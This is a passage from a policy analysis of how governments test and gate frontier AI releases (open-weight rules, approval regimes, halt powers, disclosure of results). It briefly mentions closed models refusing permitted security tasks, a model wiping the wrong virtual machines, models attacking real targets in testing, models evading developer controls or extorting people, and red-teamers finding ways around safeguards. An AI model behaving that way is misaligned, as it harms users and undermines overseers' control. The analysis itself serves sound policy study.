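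In October, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that look for vulnerabilities. The draft could affect open-weight models if officials treated publishing weights as an export.

### The case for open-weight models

Customers can run an open-weight model on their own computers without sending confidential data to another company, and AFP reports in The Straits Times that open-weight models cost a fraction of what closed models do. Customers also depend less on a single supplier, because other companies can host a model whose weights are published. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity.

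Open-weight models can also help people defend their systems. Mistral reports that Large 4 solved 93% of the exercises in Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, while closed models scored near zero because they refused parts of the work. Defenders often have to prove that a flaw is real before anyone will fix it, and refusals stop them too. Mistral has an interest in making this argument, and a model that does these tasks also helps attackers, but refusals are a drawback of relying only on closed models.

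Critics also suspect closed developers of wanting rules that hold back their competitors. News Anyway's *China's Open-Source AI Strategy Splits Silicon Valley Over Kimi K3* (2026) reports that after K3's release, OpenAI's head of strategy, Dean Ball, suggested the Trump administration's best move would be to create regulatory risk around Chinese open-weight models. He later said this was a prediction, not a recommendation, and that he supported open models until AI became too dangerous. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science council, accused OpenAI and Anthropic of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Secret testing criteria would add to this suspicion, while published criteria would let open-weight developers see whether the rule treats them fairly.

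Defenders of open release also argue that a new model adds little risk if people can already download one that is nearly as capable. OpenAI relied partly on this argument for gpt-oss. The argument is sound for a single release but weaker when every developer uses it. In SecureBio's tests, gpt-oss scored roughly four points higher than DeepSeek's model. If each new open-weight model beat the last by that margin on a benchmark of dangerous knowledge, five releases would add 20 points, although no developer would have added more than four.

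The FRONTIER Act only partly settles which comparison counts. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information available in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model", so a developer could not claim this exclusion by pointing to answers from another company's model. But the bill counts help with weapons only if it is "not publicly available", and a developer could argue that help from a downloadable model is publicly available.

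Because open-weight models lag behind closed ones, governments also get some warning. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, close to Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months for cyber ability. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which solved UK AISI's hardest network simulation, in September 2026. With a lag of six to eight months, an open-weight model with similar skills would appear between March and May 2027. Defenders can use that time to repair their systems, but only if the developers of closed models let someone test those models first. The lag may be shorter in other fields. In SecureBio's biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss matched o3, which was only a few months older.

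Hostile retraining would be expensive for small developers. A test like OpenAI's, with $1 million of computing, would add 1% to the cost of a $100 million model and a third to the cost of a $3 million one. The test also requires specialist staff and creates a dangerous copy of the model that someone could steal. A compute threshold would exempt most small developers. For the rest, a state laboratory could do the retraining at public expense, which would also keep the dangerous copies in fewer places.

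### Three ways to write the rule

A commitment could require a second test before the developer publishes the weights. Testers could reuse most of their results from the hosted version and spend the extra time on retrained copies of the final model. If Mistral had given a laboratory the model on 6 October, a 30-day rule would have delayed the weights until 5 November, a week later than they appeared. The delay would be longest for developers that publish weights on the day they release the model.

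Another option is to require a staged release, in which the developer first offers the model only as a service. Mistral and Moonshot already do this by choice. The developer can then see how people try to misuse the model and can still decide not to publish the weights. But it sees only what people do with the safeguards in place, so a hosted period cannot replace tests of altered versions. A university group may not have the computers to run a public service. Mistral and Moonshot also announced a date for the weights along with the preview, which makes it more awkward to withhold them if a test goes badly.

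Governments could also set a lower compute threshold for open-weight models, such as 10^25 compared with 10^26 for closed ones. This would catch some efficient models that the higher threshold misses, but it would also cover models that pose little danger. *Beyond the Binary* points out that the ten most downloaded open-weight models differ substantially in capability and risk, and it objects to judging them as a single class.

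A limit on ability avoids much of this problem if it applies to the version of the model that an attacker could use. Suppose the limit is 50 out of 100 hacking tasks, and a model solves 30 with its safeguards on and 70 after an attacker retrains it. The developer could offer the model as a service but could not publish its weights. A weaker model that solves only 20 after such retraining could be published. The same limit would apply to both kinds of release, and an outsider could see why the results differ. Combined with a second test, this is probably the best of these designs, although it depends on choosing a realistic attacker, and a hosted model would still need protection against theft.

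No country can make such a rule work alone. If Aldria requires a second test and Berrin does not, people in Aldria can still download a model that a Berrin company publishes without one. If the company only hosted the model, Aldria could at least order it to stop serving Aldrian customers. The Singapore Consensus calls managing these risks an "area of mutual interest", partly because open-weight models spread across borders.

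## What a test result can do to a release

A test protects people only if a bad result can change what happens next. Suppose Aldria's laboratory finds, a month before a planned launch, that a new model can break into a typical hospital network in half of its attempts. If testing is advisory, the laboratory tells the developer, which can fix the problem or launch anyway. If the developer must also notify the state, officials can warn hospitals but cannot stop the launch. If the launch needs approval, the developer must wait until officials consent. Some governments also have, or want, the power to order a halt to a model before or after release.

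| Arrangement | Who acts | On what finding | By when | What the release depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US agreements and UK testing | Testers advise, developer decides | Whatever the testers find | No deadline | Developer's decision |
| EU notification | Provider tells the Commission | Training compute above 10^25 | Two weeks | Provider's decision, within its other legal duties |
| California SB 53 | Developer reports to the state | Its own risk assessments, and any critical safety incident | Every three months for internal use, 15 days for most incidents | Developer's decision, once it has published a report |
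| China's filing | Internet regulator accepts the filing or sends it back | Security assessment against set pass marks | Before public launch | Regulator's acceptance |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | NSA makes recommendations | Cyber, chemical, biological or radiological danger | 30 days, with a possible 30 more | Carrying out the recommendations, unless the review is late |

### Advice

Advisory testing works well when the testers find something the developer also wants to fix. After CAISI reported the two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI repaired them within one business day, by its own account. The repair took little work, and no company wants strangers taking over its customers' sessions. The choice would be harder if testers recommended delaying a flagship model by three months. Neither the American agreements nor the British arrangement obliges a developer to follow such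 advice, so there is no binding decision to appeal.

Executive Order 14409 follows the same design on paper, and its compulsory parts apply to the government rather than AI developers. Agencies must strengthen their cyber defences, and the attorney general must give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, according to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026). On the day of the signing, Representative Gottheimer objected that the order's "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth" (*Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026).

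A government can strengthen advice by requiring the developer to answer it in writing, without taking the power to block a release. The FRONTIER Act would do this for recommendations from verification organisations. A developer that rejects a recommendation would then leave a record, which a court or a journalist may read after an accident.

### Notification

Notification duties differ in what the developer has to report. In the EU's two-week notice, a provider tells the Commission that a model has crossed, or will cross, the compute threshold. The notice contains no test result, and a provider could send it months before anyone has run a test. The results come later, in a report on the model's risks and safeguards that signatories to the Code of Practice give the Commission's AI Office around the time the model goes on the market. Providers of models with systemic risk must also report serious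 incidents.

Under California's SB 53, a developer publishes a report of its own conclusions when it deploys a new model, so the state and the public receive it at the same time. The developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert an authority if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury.

In the hospital example, the developer could comply with both laws and launch on 1 April. The Commission would probably learn of the hacking ability from the model report, and California from the published report. Neither would have time to act before the launch unless the developer reported early. Officials could still use the notice to prepare for an attack, and the developer could not later claim ignorance, but a duty to notify at release mainly helps deal with the consequences.

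California may go further. Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, reports that the state published recommendations on 18 November that include ways for it to respond to emergencies. The FRONTIER Act could limit this, because its July text would prevent states from requiring certification or "other approval" before a model's release where the requirement concerns catastrophic risk.

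### Approval in China

In China, a generative AI service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people cannot lawfully open to the public until the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has accepted its filing. The provider assesses the service itself or hires an assessor, then submits the results to the regulator's provincial office. Provincial officials can run their own tests before they pass the file to the national office. If they find faults, the provider can correct them and submit again. The rules do not cover models that a company develops without offering them to the Chinese public.

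The regulator's technical committee published the pass marks in February 2024, and they became the basis of a national standard that took effect in November 2025. The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks, which include content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination and the infringement of trade secrets. It draws at least 1,000 of these questions at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. Two smaller banks test refusals. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer. Reviewers also check at least 4,000 pieces of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable.

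These marks make the procedure predictable. A service whose true rate of acceptable answers is 89% would pass a 1,000-question test by luck about one time in six, and a service at 87% almost never would. The second refusal test stops a provider from passing by making the model refuse everything.

The Chinese standard's pass marks suit only the harms its regulator had in mind. A service can pass with 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, which may be tolerable for offensive remarks but would be reckless for working instructions to make a nerve agent. A model that is good at breaking into networks could also pass, because the questions test the content of answers and hardly cover hacking ability. If Berrin adopted the Chinese standard and Aldria required approval from a laboratory that tests for hacking, both would have an approval regime, but each could approve a model that the other had rejected.

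### Approval in American bills

Under the American AI Security Act, a developer could generally release a model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyber attacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would receive access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, MeriTalk reports.

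How strict this is depends on what the NSA may recommend. A developer can meet a condition like "Block these 40 kinds of request" in a week, but "Do not release the model until it can no longer do this" could amount to a ban, since developers don't always know how to remove an ability. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would write the detailed regulations with the NSA, the Defense Department and others. The regulations would need to specify how far a recommendation can go, who decides whether the developer has carried it out, and where the developer can appeal.

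Another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Senate, would set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy. Nobody could deploy a covered system unless its developer was taking part, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes this as making deployment conditional on compliance. But a developer could comply by submitting its model and then release it even after a terrible result, unless some other rule stopped it. The bill would therefore make testing compulsory but leave the result advisory, although newspapers could fairly describe both bills as "mandatory testing before release".

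### Powers to stop a release

A halt power leaves the developer free to release until officials act, so the state has to start the process and justify it.

| Power | Who decides | On what finding | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Secretary of Commerce | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Not reported |
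| EU AI Act | European Commission | That the measure is necessary and appropriate | No fixed limit |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposal) | Secretary of Homeland Security | The system has caused one of certain catastrophic incidents | Not reported |

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, in the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, has the most detailed procedure. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use. A restriction could be narrow, such as a ban on access through one channel or for one group of customers. Officials could therefore stop a hacking model from running unattended but let hospitals use it to find flaws in their own systems.

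The Secretary would normally start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. Unless the danger is too close, the developer must have a chance to fix the problem and be heard before the order. If the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March and the developer asks for a hearing on 11 March, the last day to do so, the Secretary has until 10 April to decide. The order lapses on 15 April, 45 days after service, which leaves five days after a 10 April decision to issue a final order. If the developer asks on 2 March instead, the decision is due by 1 April and the provisional order lapses a week after the decision, by 8 April at the latest. A prompt request can therefore shorten the provisional order, but it also lets the Secretary issue a final order sooner.

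A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at that time. The Secretary couldn't issue a second provisional order on the same facts. If the government failed to decide on a hearing request in time, the provisional order would lapse and the model could return.

At the hearing, the Secretary bears a light burden of proof and must show only that "adequate evidence" supports the order. But the Secretary also decides the outcome and can choose the hearing officer. Courts could not review a provisional order, except on constitutional claims, until a final order had followed it. Even then, a judge could set the order aside only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, so a developer might lose despite having the better scientific argument.

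The finding may also be easier to make than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster. Read literally, only the risk has to be present or impending, so the disaster could be two years away. A court might instead give "imminent" its ordinary meaning. The bill sets no minimum probability, so one Secretary could act on a 10% chance of disaster and another could ignore it.

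The bill also gives the government an incentive not to publish its methods. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment before making the finding, but only if the department has published relevant methods, so withholding them would spare the department from having to show that it had followed them. Requiring a technical assessment in every final order would remove this incentive.

An order would also cover altered versions of the model, such as fine-tuned or compressed copies. Unless it provided otherwise, it would extend to any later model trained in substantial part on the halted model's outputs, which closes a gap in the bill's compute threshold. Violations could carry penalties of $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could face up to ten years in prison. An order could not retrieve published weights, because it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors,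 and people who knowingly act with them.

Testing would connect to this power through verification organisations, which would have 72 hours after finding an imminent catastrophic risk to refer it to the Secretary.

Anthropic's draft has the same 72-hour limit but leaves the decision to a judge. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays a Politico report, the Commerce Department would ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. The model would presumably stay in use until the judge ruled, while the FRONTIER Act's order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. A two-day wait for a ruling matters if the model is helping someone attack a power grid, but the judge is valuable protection for a company that officials dislike. Emergency hearings can be quick, so a temporary order from a judge within 48 hours would preserve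 much of the speed and much of the protection.

Anthropic's draft also covers fewer dangers. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyber attack, or a model evading its developer's controls. The FRONTIER Act adds chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as crimes such as extortion by a model acting without meaningful human oversight. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic would be subject to whichever bill passed, so its preference for a judge serves its own interest, though that doesn't make the argument for one wrong.

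Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to request documents, evaluate a model itself, and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and it can make any resulting promises legally binding. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million. A company violating an order under the FRONTIER Act would owe the same amount in penalties after 60 days.

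Other American proposals are less developed. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to remain technically able to shut down their systems. Crowell & Moring reports that the government could order a shutdown when systems cause certain catastrophic incidents, so a test result alone would not be enough to trigger one. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws.

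### What happened in June 2026

The United States restricted two companies' models in June without any of these powers. The events began only days after the government had promised a voluntary system.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| 12 June | Commerce Department applies export controls to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 26 June | OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 as a limited preview, at the government's request |
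| 8 July | Axios reports that the administration has cleared a broad launch |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 becomes available to the public |

Export controls restrict who may receive a technology abroad, or which foreigners may receive it at home. Anthropic responded by suspending both models for all its customers for nearly three weeks, according to CNA. When OpenAI launched its preview on 26 June, its main competitor's best models were still unavailable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told customers it was "bad news" that the company could not offer the open launch it had planned.

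The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that these steps amount to licensing because officials decided who could have the models early and when the public could have them. It calls the export controls an implicit threat to every developer and says the June order and the restrictions that followed starkly contradict each other.

The administration's formal answer is the order's disclaimer of compulsory licensing. The order also opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation", and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has since encouraged companies to engage in "self-policing". The legal defence is stronger than it first appears, because the disclaimer begins "Nothing in this section" and so limits only how people may read that part of the order. It leaves the government's existing export powers unchanged,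 so the administration could restrict Anthropic under another law without breaching its own order.

But the defence shows only that the order created no licence. In June, a government directive took away one company's use of its best models, and another company changed its launch when officials asked. In practice, both releases depended on government consent. This may not hold for every developer, because the record contains only two cases, both within a month and during a panic about hacking. No company in the record refused a request and launched anyway. If one did and the government took no action, the licensing argument would be much weaker.

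The June system also lacked the stated standards and findings that make approval useful for safety. The government published no result showing that Anthropic's models had failed a test and no standard that GPT-5.6 had to meet. China's regulator, by contrast, publishes pass marks, and the FRONTIER Act would require a written finding, criteria for lifting the order, and a hearing. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Outsiders cannot tell, because the government was also in a legal fight with Anthropic at the time, and the directive would have looked the same whether the model was dangerous or the company was disfavoured.

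The FRONTIER Act would improve on this somewhat. Its emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue if an official used another method. But an official could still restrict a model through export controls by giving a different reason, such as keeping a technology from a rival country.

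Much of what happened in June could also happen again under the bill's procedure. A provisional order can last 45 days, more than twice as long as Anthropic's suspension, and no judge would ordinarily review it in that time. The Secretary would have to notify Congress within three days and offer a hearing, which are real protections. The duty to publish covers final orders and decisions to lift an order, but not a provisional order that lapses.

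### Why a government might want a veto

The main argument for approval is that a developer can expect to profit from a release that does more harm than good on average. Suppose a release would earn its developer $500 million, give customers another $1 billion in benefits, and carry a 2% chance of an accident causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $2 billion, which exceeds the total benefit of $1.5 billion, so the model should not be released. But a company worth $20 billion cannot lose more than $20 billion, so its own expected loss is only $400 million, less than the $500 million it would earn.

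Making the company pay for accidents doesn't solve this, because it could go bankrupt long before it had paid for the damage. Advice doesn't solve it either, since the developer already knows the odds. Somebody who takes the full $100 billion in damage into account has to be able to refuse the release.

The argument is stronger when harm can't be reversed. Wrongly delaying a model loses a month or two of its benefits, but nobody can undo a wrong release once the weights are public or an attack has happened. This supports a stricter rule for irreversible steps than for a hosted preview, which the developer can end in an afternoon. It gives little support to requiring approval for every release.

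### Why the veto can go wrong

Good approval decisions depend on accurate tests. If 5 of every 100 models are dangerous, a test that flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones would flag 4 dangerous models and 9 or 10 safe ones. If the state blocked every flagged model, about 70% of the blocked models would be safe. It would also approve one dangerous model, and customers might trust that model more because of the approval.

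False alarms may still be worth their cost. If delaying a safe model costs $300 million, the test above costs about $700 million for each dangerous model it stops. That is cheap if those models could cause disasters on the scale of the previous example. If the test flagged 30% of safe models, the cost would rise to about $2.1 billion. Supporters and opponents of approval often disagree about these numbers without stating them, and nobody yet has good estimates of either error rate.

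Tests may get worse as models become more capable. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told AP that it is getting harder to understand why models do what they do. That is a good reason to want more scrutiny, but also to be careful about making a release depend on one pass mark.

The second objection is capture, meaning that the regulator comes to serve someone other than the public. Companies could press an approving agency to go easy on them or to be hard on their competitors. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who holds back one company's model while clearing a competitor in which his family has invested. An advisory body is a less valuable target because its findings can't block a release. Still, the White House has put pressure on CAISSI even though it has no veto, which suggests that the danger is real.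 Giving CAISSI a veto while keeping its informal reporting line would be worse than giving it none, unless the law also required written reasons and a right of appeal.

Officials may refuse models too often, just as developers may release them too often. The public will blame officials who approve a model that then causes a disaster, but few people will ever know if officials refuse one that would have helped thousands of patients. Deadlines and appeals correct this bias better than asking officials to be brave, so the details of an approval rule matter a great deal.

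### Deadlines and the burden of proof

Under the American AI Security Act, a developer may release its model if the government does not finish the review in time. If a laboratory can complete 24 reviews a year and 70 covered models arrive each year, 46 of them, about two-thirds, would be released without a finished review. A law that makes developers wait would leave 46 models in a queue after one year and 92 after two. Both laws could contain the sentence "no covered model may be released without a review".

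The default also affects how each side behaves. If a model can be released when its review is late, a developer gains by answering the testers' questions slowly or submitting three models in the same week, and a government that opposes the law can weaken it by cutting the testing budget. If the model must wait for its review, developers have good reason to help the testers and will probably lobby for a larger laboratory. But an agency could then block a model by doing nothing, without giving a reason that anyone could appeal.

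The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive, which will be common. Suppose the law allows release only if a model's success rate on a dangerous task is below 1%, and the model has failed all 30 of its attempts. The true rate could still be nearly 10%, so a developer that has to prove safety with 95% confidence would need about 300 failures in a row. If the state has to prove danger at the same confidence level, it could not do so either. It would need at least two successes in 30 attempts, because a model with a true rate of exactly 1% would succeed at least once about a quarter of the time.

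| Who has to prove the case | If the review is late | Model with 30 failures in 30 attempts | Model still under review at the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Release | Released | Released |
| State | Wait | Released | Held |
| Developer | Release | Held | Released |
| Developer | Wait | Held | Held |

All four rows describe approval regimes, and the first is barely stronger than compulsory advice. The last could keep every new model off the market if the laboratory were small or the tests were demanding.

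The choice need not be the same for all models. A law could put the burden on the state at first and move it to the developer if an early test finds a specific danger, such as a completed attack on a simulated network. If a review runs late, the law could let the developer release the model to selected partners while the public launch and the publication of weights wait. The laboratory's delay would then cost the developer only some of its sales, and the state could still veto publication of the weights, which nobody can reverse.

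## Who gets to see the results

American and British testers can only advise developers, so a developer that dislikes their findings can launch anyway. The consequences for the developer depend on who else knows about the findings. Unless they see the report, hospitals can't use it to protect themselves against the model's hacking ability, and customers can't use it to choose a safer model.

### What a government can disclose

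A government that tests a model can disclose or withhold four things: the fact that the test took place, the method, the findings, and what the developer changed as a result. It can publish each one, give it to a regulator in confidence, or classify it.

| | Public | Regulator only | Classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact of the test | Anyone can notice that a test is missing | Only the regulator can notice | Allied governments may not know there is a result to ask for |
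| Method | Other laboratories can repeat the test, and developers can train for it | The regulator can judge whether the test was hard enough | Only cleared staff can judge it |
| Findings | Customers can compare models, and attackers can pick the most useful one | The regulator can act but can't fully explain why | Officials can act, but most people who run hospitals or banks can't learn the reason |
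| Developer's changes | Anyone can ask whether the repair fits the problem | The regulator can check the repair | Outsiders may never know there was a problem |

Confidentiality rules mostly protect the developer, which usually knows the results and can publish them. Classification, which protects the state, can keep results from the developer too. A company whose engineers have no security clearances might learn that its model crossed a threshold but not which tasks the model solved, and would then find the ability hard to remove. Executive Order 14409 allows officials to withhold such details, since it has them share classified assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

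### System cards

Most public information about tests of frontier models comes from developers' system cards. A good card covers all four matters and includes embarrassing findings, as OpenAI's did when it described GPT-5.6 Sol wiping the wrong virtual machines. But without a law, the developer decides what the card includes and when to publish it.

Three releases in 2025 show how much that discretion allows. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March, called the release experimental, and published a model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published its card about six weeks later. Google's and OpenAI's explanations depended on what "release" and "frontier" meant, which the voluntary pledges had left open.

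California's SB 53 now requires the developer of a covered model to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys the model, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 was well above the law's compute threshold, so publishing its report six weeks late would now be a violation. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how much outside evaluators were involved.

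California's law is weaker on detail because it doesn't prescribe how to report a test. One developer could list every task and success rate, while another could write only that its assessment found an acceptable level of risk. According to Singer and colleagues, one question California still has to settle is how detailed developers' safety frameworks should be.

Its redaction rule is better because readers know when something is missing and investigators can recover it after an accident. Developers may remove material to protect trade secrets, their own security, public safety or national security, but they must keep the full text for five years and describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

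### Reports that only officials see

Under the EU's Code of Practice, the AI Office gets the full model report, but signatories publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Code allows redactions in the AI Office's copy where national security law requires them. If an American agency classified a finding about an American model, the developer might have to leave it out of that copy, and European officials could miss the result that most worried the American government.

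The FRONTIER Act would make more information public. A developer would publish its report on a new model and a redacted version of its annual audit, while the Commerce Department would receive the verification organisation's findings directly. Under the bill's exception for confidential deployments, officials could still see a report months before the public does.

The White House Accord has no comparable duty. According to Baker Botts, a committee of the company's own board reviews the audit reports. Reuters' list of milestones from the December meeting does not mention publication.

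| Arrangement | What the public gets | What officials get |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary system cards | Whatever the developer includes | Nothing more by right |
| California SB 53 | Transparency report, possibly redacted | Also summaries of risk from internal use |
| EU Code of Practice | Summary, where necessary | Full model report |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Model report and redacted audit | Also the verification organisation's report |
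| UK AISI | Results it chooses to publish | All its findings |
| Executive Order 14409 | No results so far | Classified assessments |
| White House Accord | Nothing specified in the milestones | Nothing specified in the milestones |

### Selective publication in Britain

UK AISI publishes more about its methods than any other arrangement in the table requires. Its Zero Energy results included running times, costs and the faulty router setting. It also published an account of its own failure in July, when models under test attacked real targets. But AISI chooses what to publish, and results often appear after a model's release. It published its findings on GPT-6 Astra's supply-chain attacks after OpenAI had begun releasing the model, and it planned its main tests of Kimi K3 for after the weights were public.

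Late results are still useful to defenders, although some customers will already have built products on the model. Selective publication is a more serious problem than delay. If a laboratory tested 20 models and found weak safeguards in eight, but published six reports, only one of them bad, readers would see a failure rate of 17% instead of 40%. If the laboratory also listed all 20 tests, even without their findings, readers would at least know that 14 reports were missing.

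If a laboratory publishes only good results, developers and journalists will soon infer that an unpublished result is bad. The laboratory then loses the secrecy it wanted, and a developer whose report is merely late comes under suspicion. It is safer to decide what to publish before seeing the results and to treat every model the same way.

### The American framework

Executive Order 14409 classifies the process for measuring models' cyber abilities but not the voluntary framework under which developers hand models over. The text in the Federal Register requires only "appropriate" confidentiality and nondisclosure terms for the government's access to models under the framework. Axios reported in August that policymakers had expected to see the framework because it was unclassified. A White House official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

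Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft of the framework before officials went through the framework with these and other companies on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would receive the details. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that officials also told the companies they would hold a public event that month to promote the framework.

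Much of the framework leaked the same day. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers only closed-source models and explicitly does not restrict open models after their release. During the 30-day review, the government would keep models in high-security storage, limit which employees could use them, and log their access. Officials from several agencies would take part, and they encouraged companies to submit versions close to release. People briefed on the text could not tell whether a foreign government might count as a "trusted partner" with early access.

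These details don't look dangerous to publish. An attacker gains little from knowing that the government keeps access logs, and an allied government would clearly find the rule on trusted partners useful. But the leaks come from unnamed people describing a text others can't read, so no developer or ally could rely on them in a dispute.

The White House had not explained why it was keeping its framework for evaluating AI models secret. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, wrote that it was unclear whether officials had national security reasons or simply did not want comments from outside researchers. The headline quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

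In a letter on 9 September, 28 organisations asked the president to publish the framework (ARI, 2026). They ranged from Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for smaller government, to Public Citizen, a consumer group that usually wants more regulation. They accepted that the government might withhold some portions for confidentiality or national security, but asked for the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They argued that sharing the text only with the largest companies could entrench those companies, and that Congress needed the text to write its own rules.

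CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished the next day. It was still unpublished in mid-October, and there has been no public sign of its release since.

### CAISSI stops publishing

In early June, officials including the National Cyber Director told CAISSI, then called CAISI, to stop publishing assessments while the government carried out the new order, according to people familiar with the matter quoted by Hindustan Times. Testing continued internally.

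The halt was not complete at first. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese open-weight model, is dated 8 July, about three weeks after the model's release. Its joint assessment with the British institute of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, followed on 23 July. CAISI also tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its public launch that month, but has not published a comparable report on it.

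When publication stops, readers lose information like that in the GLM-5.2 report. CAISI rated the model's overall abilities as similar to those of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its hacking ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. A power grid operator could infer that by June anyone would be able to download a model that hacks roughly as well as the best models did in February.

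Members of both parties objected. In June, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He pointed out that its reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Secretary to explain the block. He added that CAISI had reportedly dropped results on propaganda and censorship from its latest evaluations of Chinese models. Under the administration's own AI plan, CAISI was to publish such evaluations "as appropriate", which, like Budd's wording, did not guarantee publication.

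By 8 November AP was reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the halt. CAISSI's website, which uses the new name, still listed the July report on GLM-5.2 under its news. Publication does not appear to have resumed since. The centre reportedly stopped because of the work of carrying out the order, but the White House had declared the framework complete three months before AP's report, so either that work is continuing or the halt has continued after the work ended.

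### What secrecy protects

Some test findings help attackers more than others. Criminals can learn which model to try from a report that a model completed a simulated attack in one of 10 attempts, but a report with the exact prompts that defeated the safeguards gives them a working method. The tester can withhold the prompts and still publish the success rate. Withholding them matters most for open-weight models, which developers can't repair after release.

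Secrecy also stops developers from training on the test tasks, and it protects their trade secrets, including the design of an unreleased model and its launch date. A government can protect those trade secrets with confidentiality terms that mostly expire at launch. The terms would continue to cover details that remain valuable to competitors, such as the model's size.

It is harder to judge whether publishing results would make developers less candid. Developers have told testers about known weaknesses in their classifiers, and they might stop if they expected those weaknesses to be made public. Under a voluntary system, a company that fears publicity can decline the test. Google, Microsoft and xAI did sign their testing agreements in May 2026, when CAISI was still publishing reports. But the CAISI reports that Budd cites are about Chinese models, so the signings are weak evidence of how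 American developers would react to bad publicity about their own.

### What secrecy costs

AP compares AI testing with American car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls and publish the data. Buyers can then choose safer cars, which gives manufacturers with poor scores a commercial reason to improve. The comparison has limits, since AI test results, unlike crash data, could show people how to cause harm. But it helps explain why publication matters most when the tester can't force a developer to act. Suppose fixing a fault would delay a launch and cost the developer $30 million. The developer might ignore a private warning, but it would have a financial reason to fix the fault if publishing the finding would cost it $50 million in cancelled contracts.

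Budd's letter adds that outside researchers build on published findings. They can also find errors in them.

Secrecy also makes it hard to distinguish a security decision from a political one. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking several AI systems in a NIST exercise and found 139 new ways around their safeguards. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports, citing Wired, that NIST finished the study but never published it. People familiar with the matter attributed this to fear of a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said publishing such studies had been "very difficult" under President Biden too. NIST declined to comment, and outsiders can't check either explanation without the study.

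Secret rules can also distort competition. Companies that attended the August briefing can prepare a model for review, while others may not know that they need to. Nolan reports that critics worry Washington may be deciding which companies get a head start. This problem would remain even if the government published every result, because it comes from hiding the rules.

### Between publishing everything and publishing nothing

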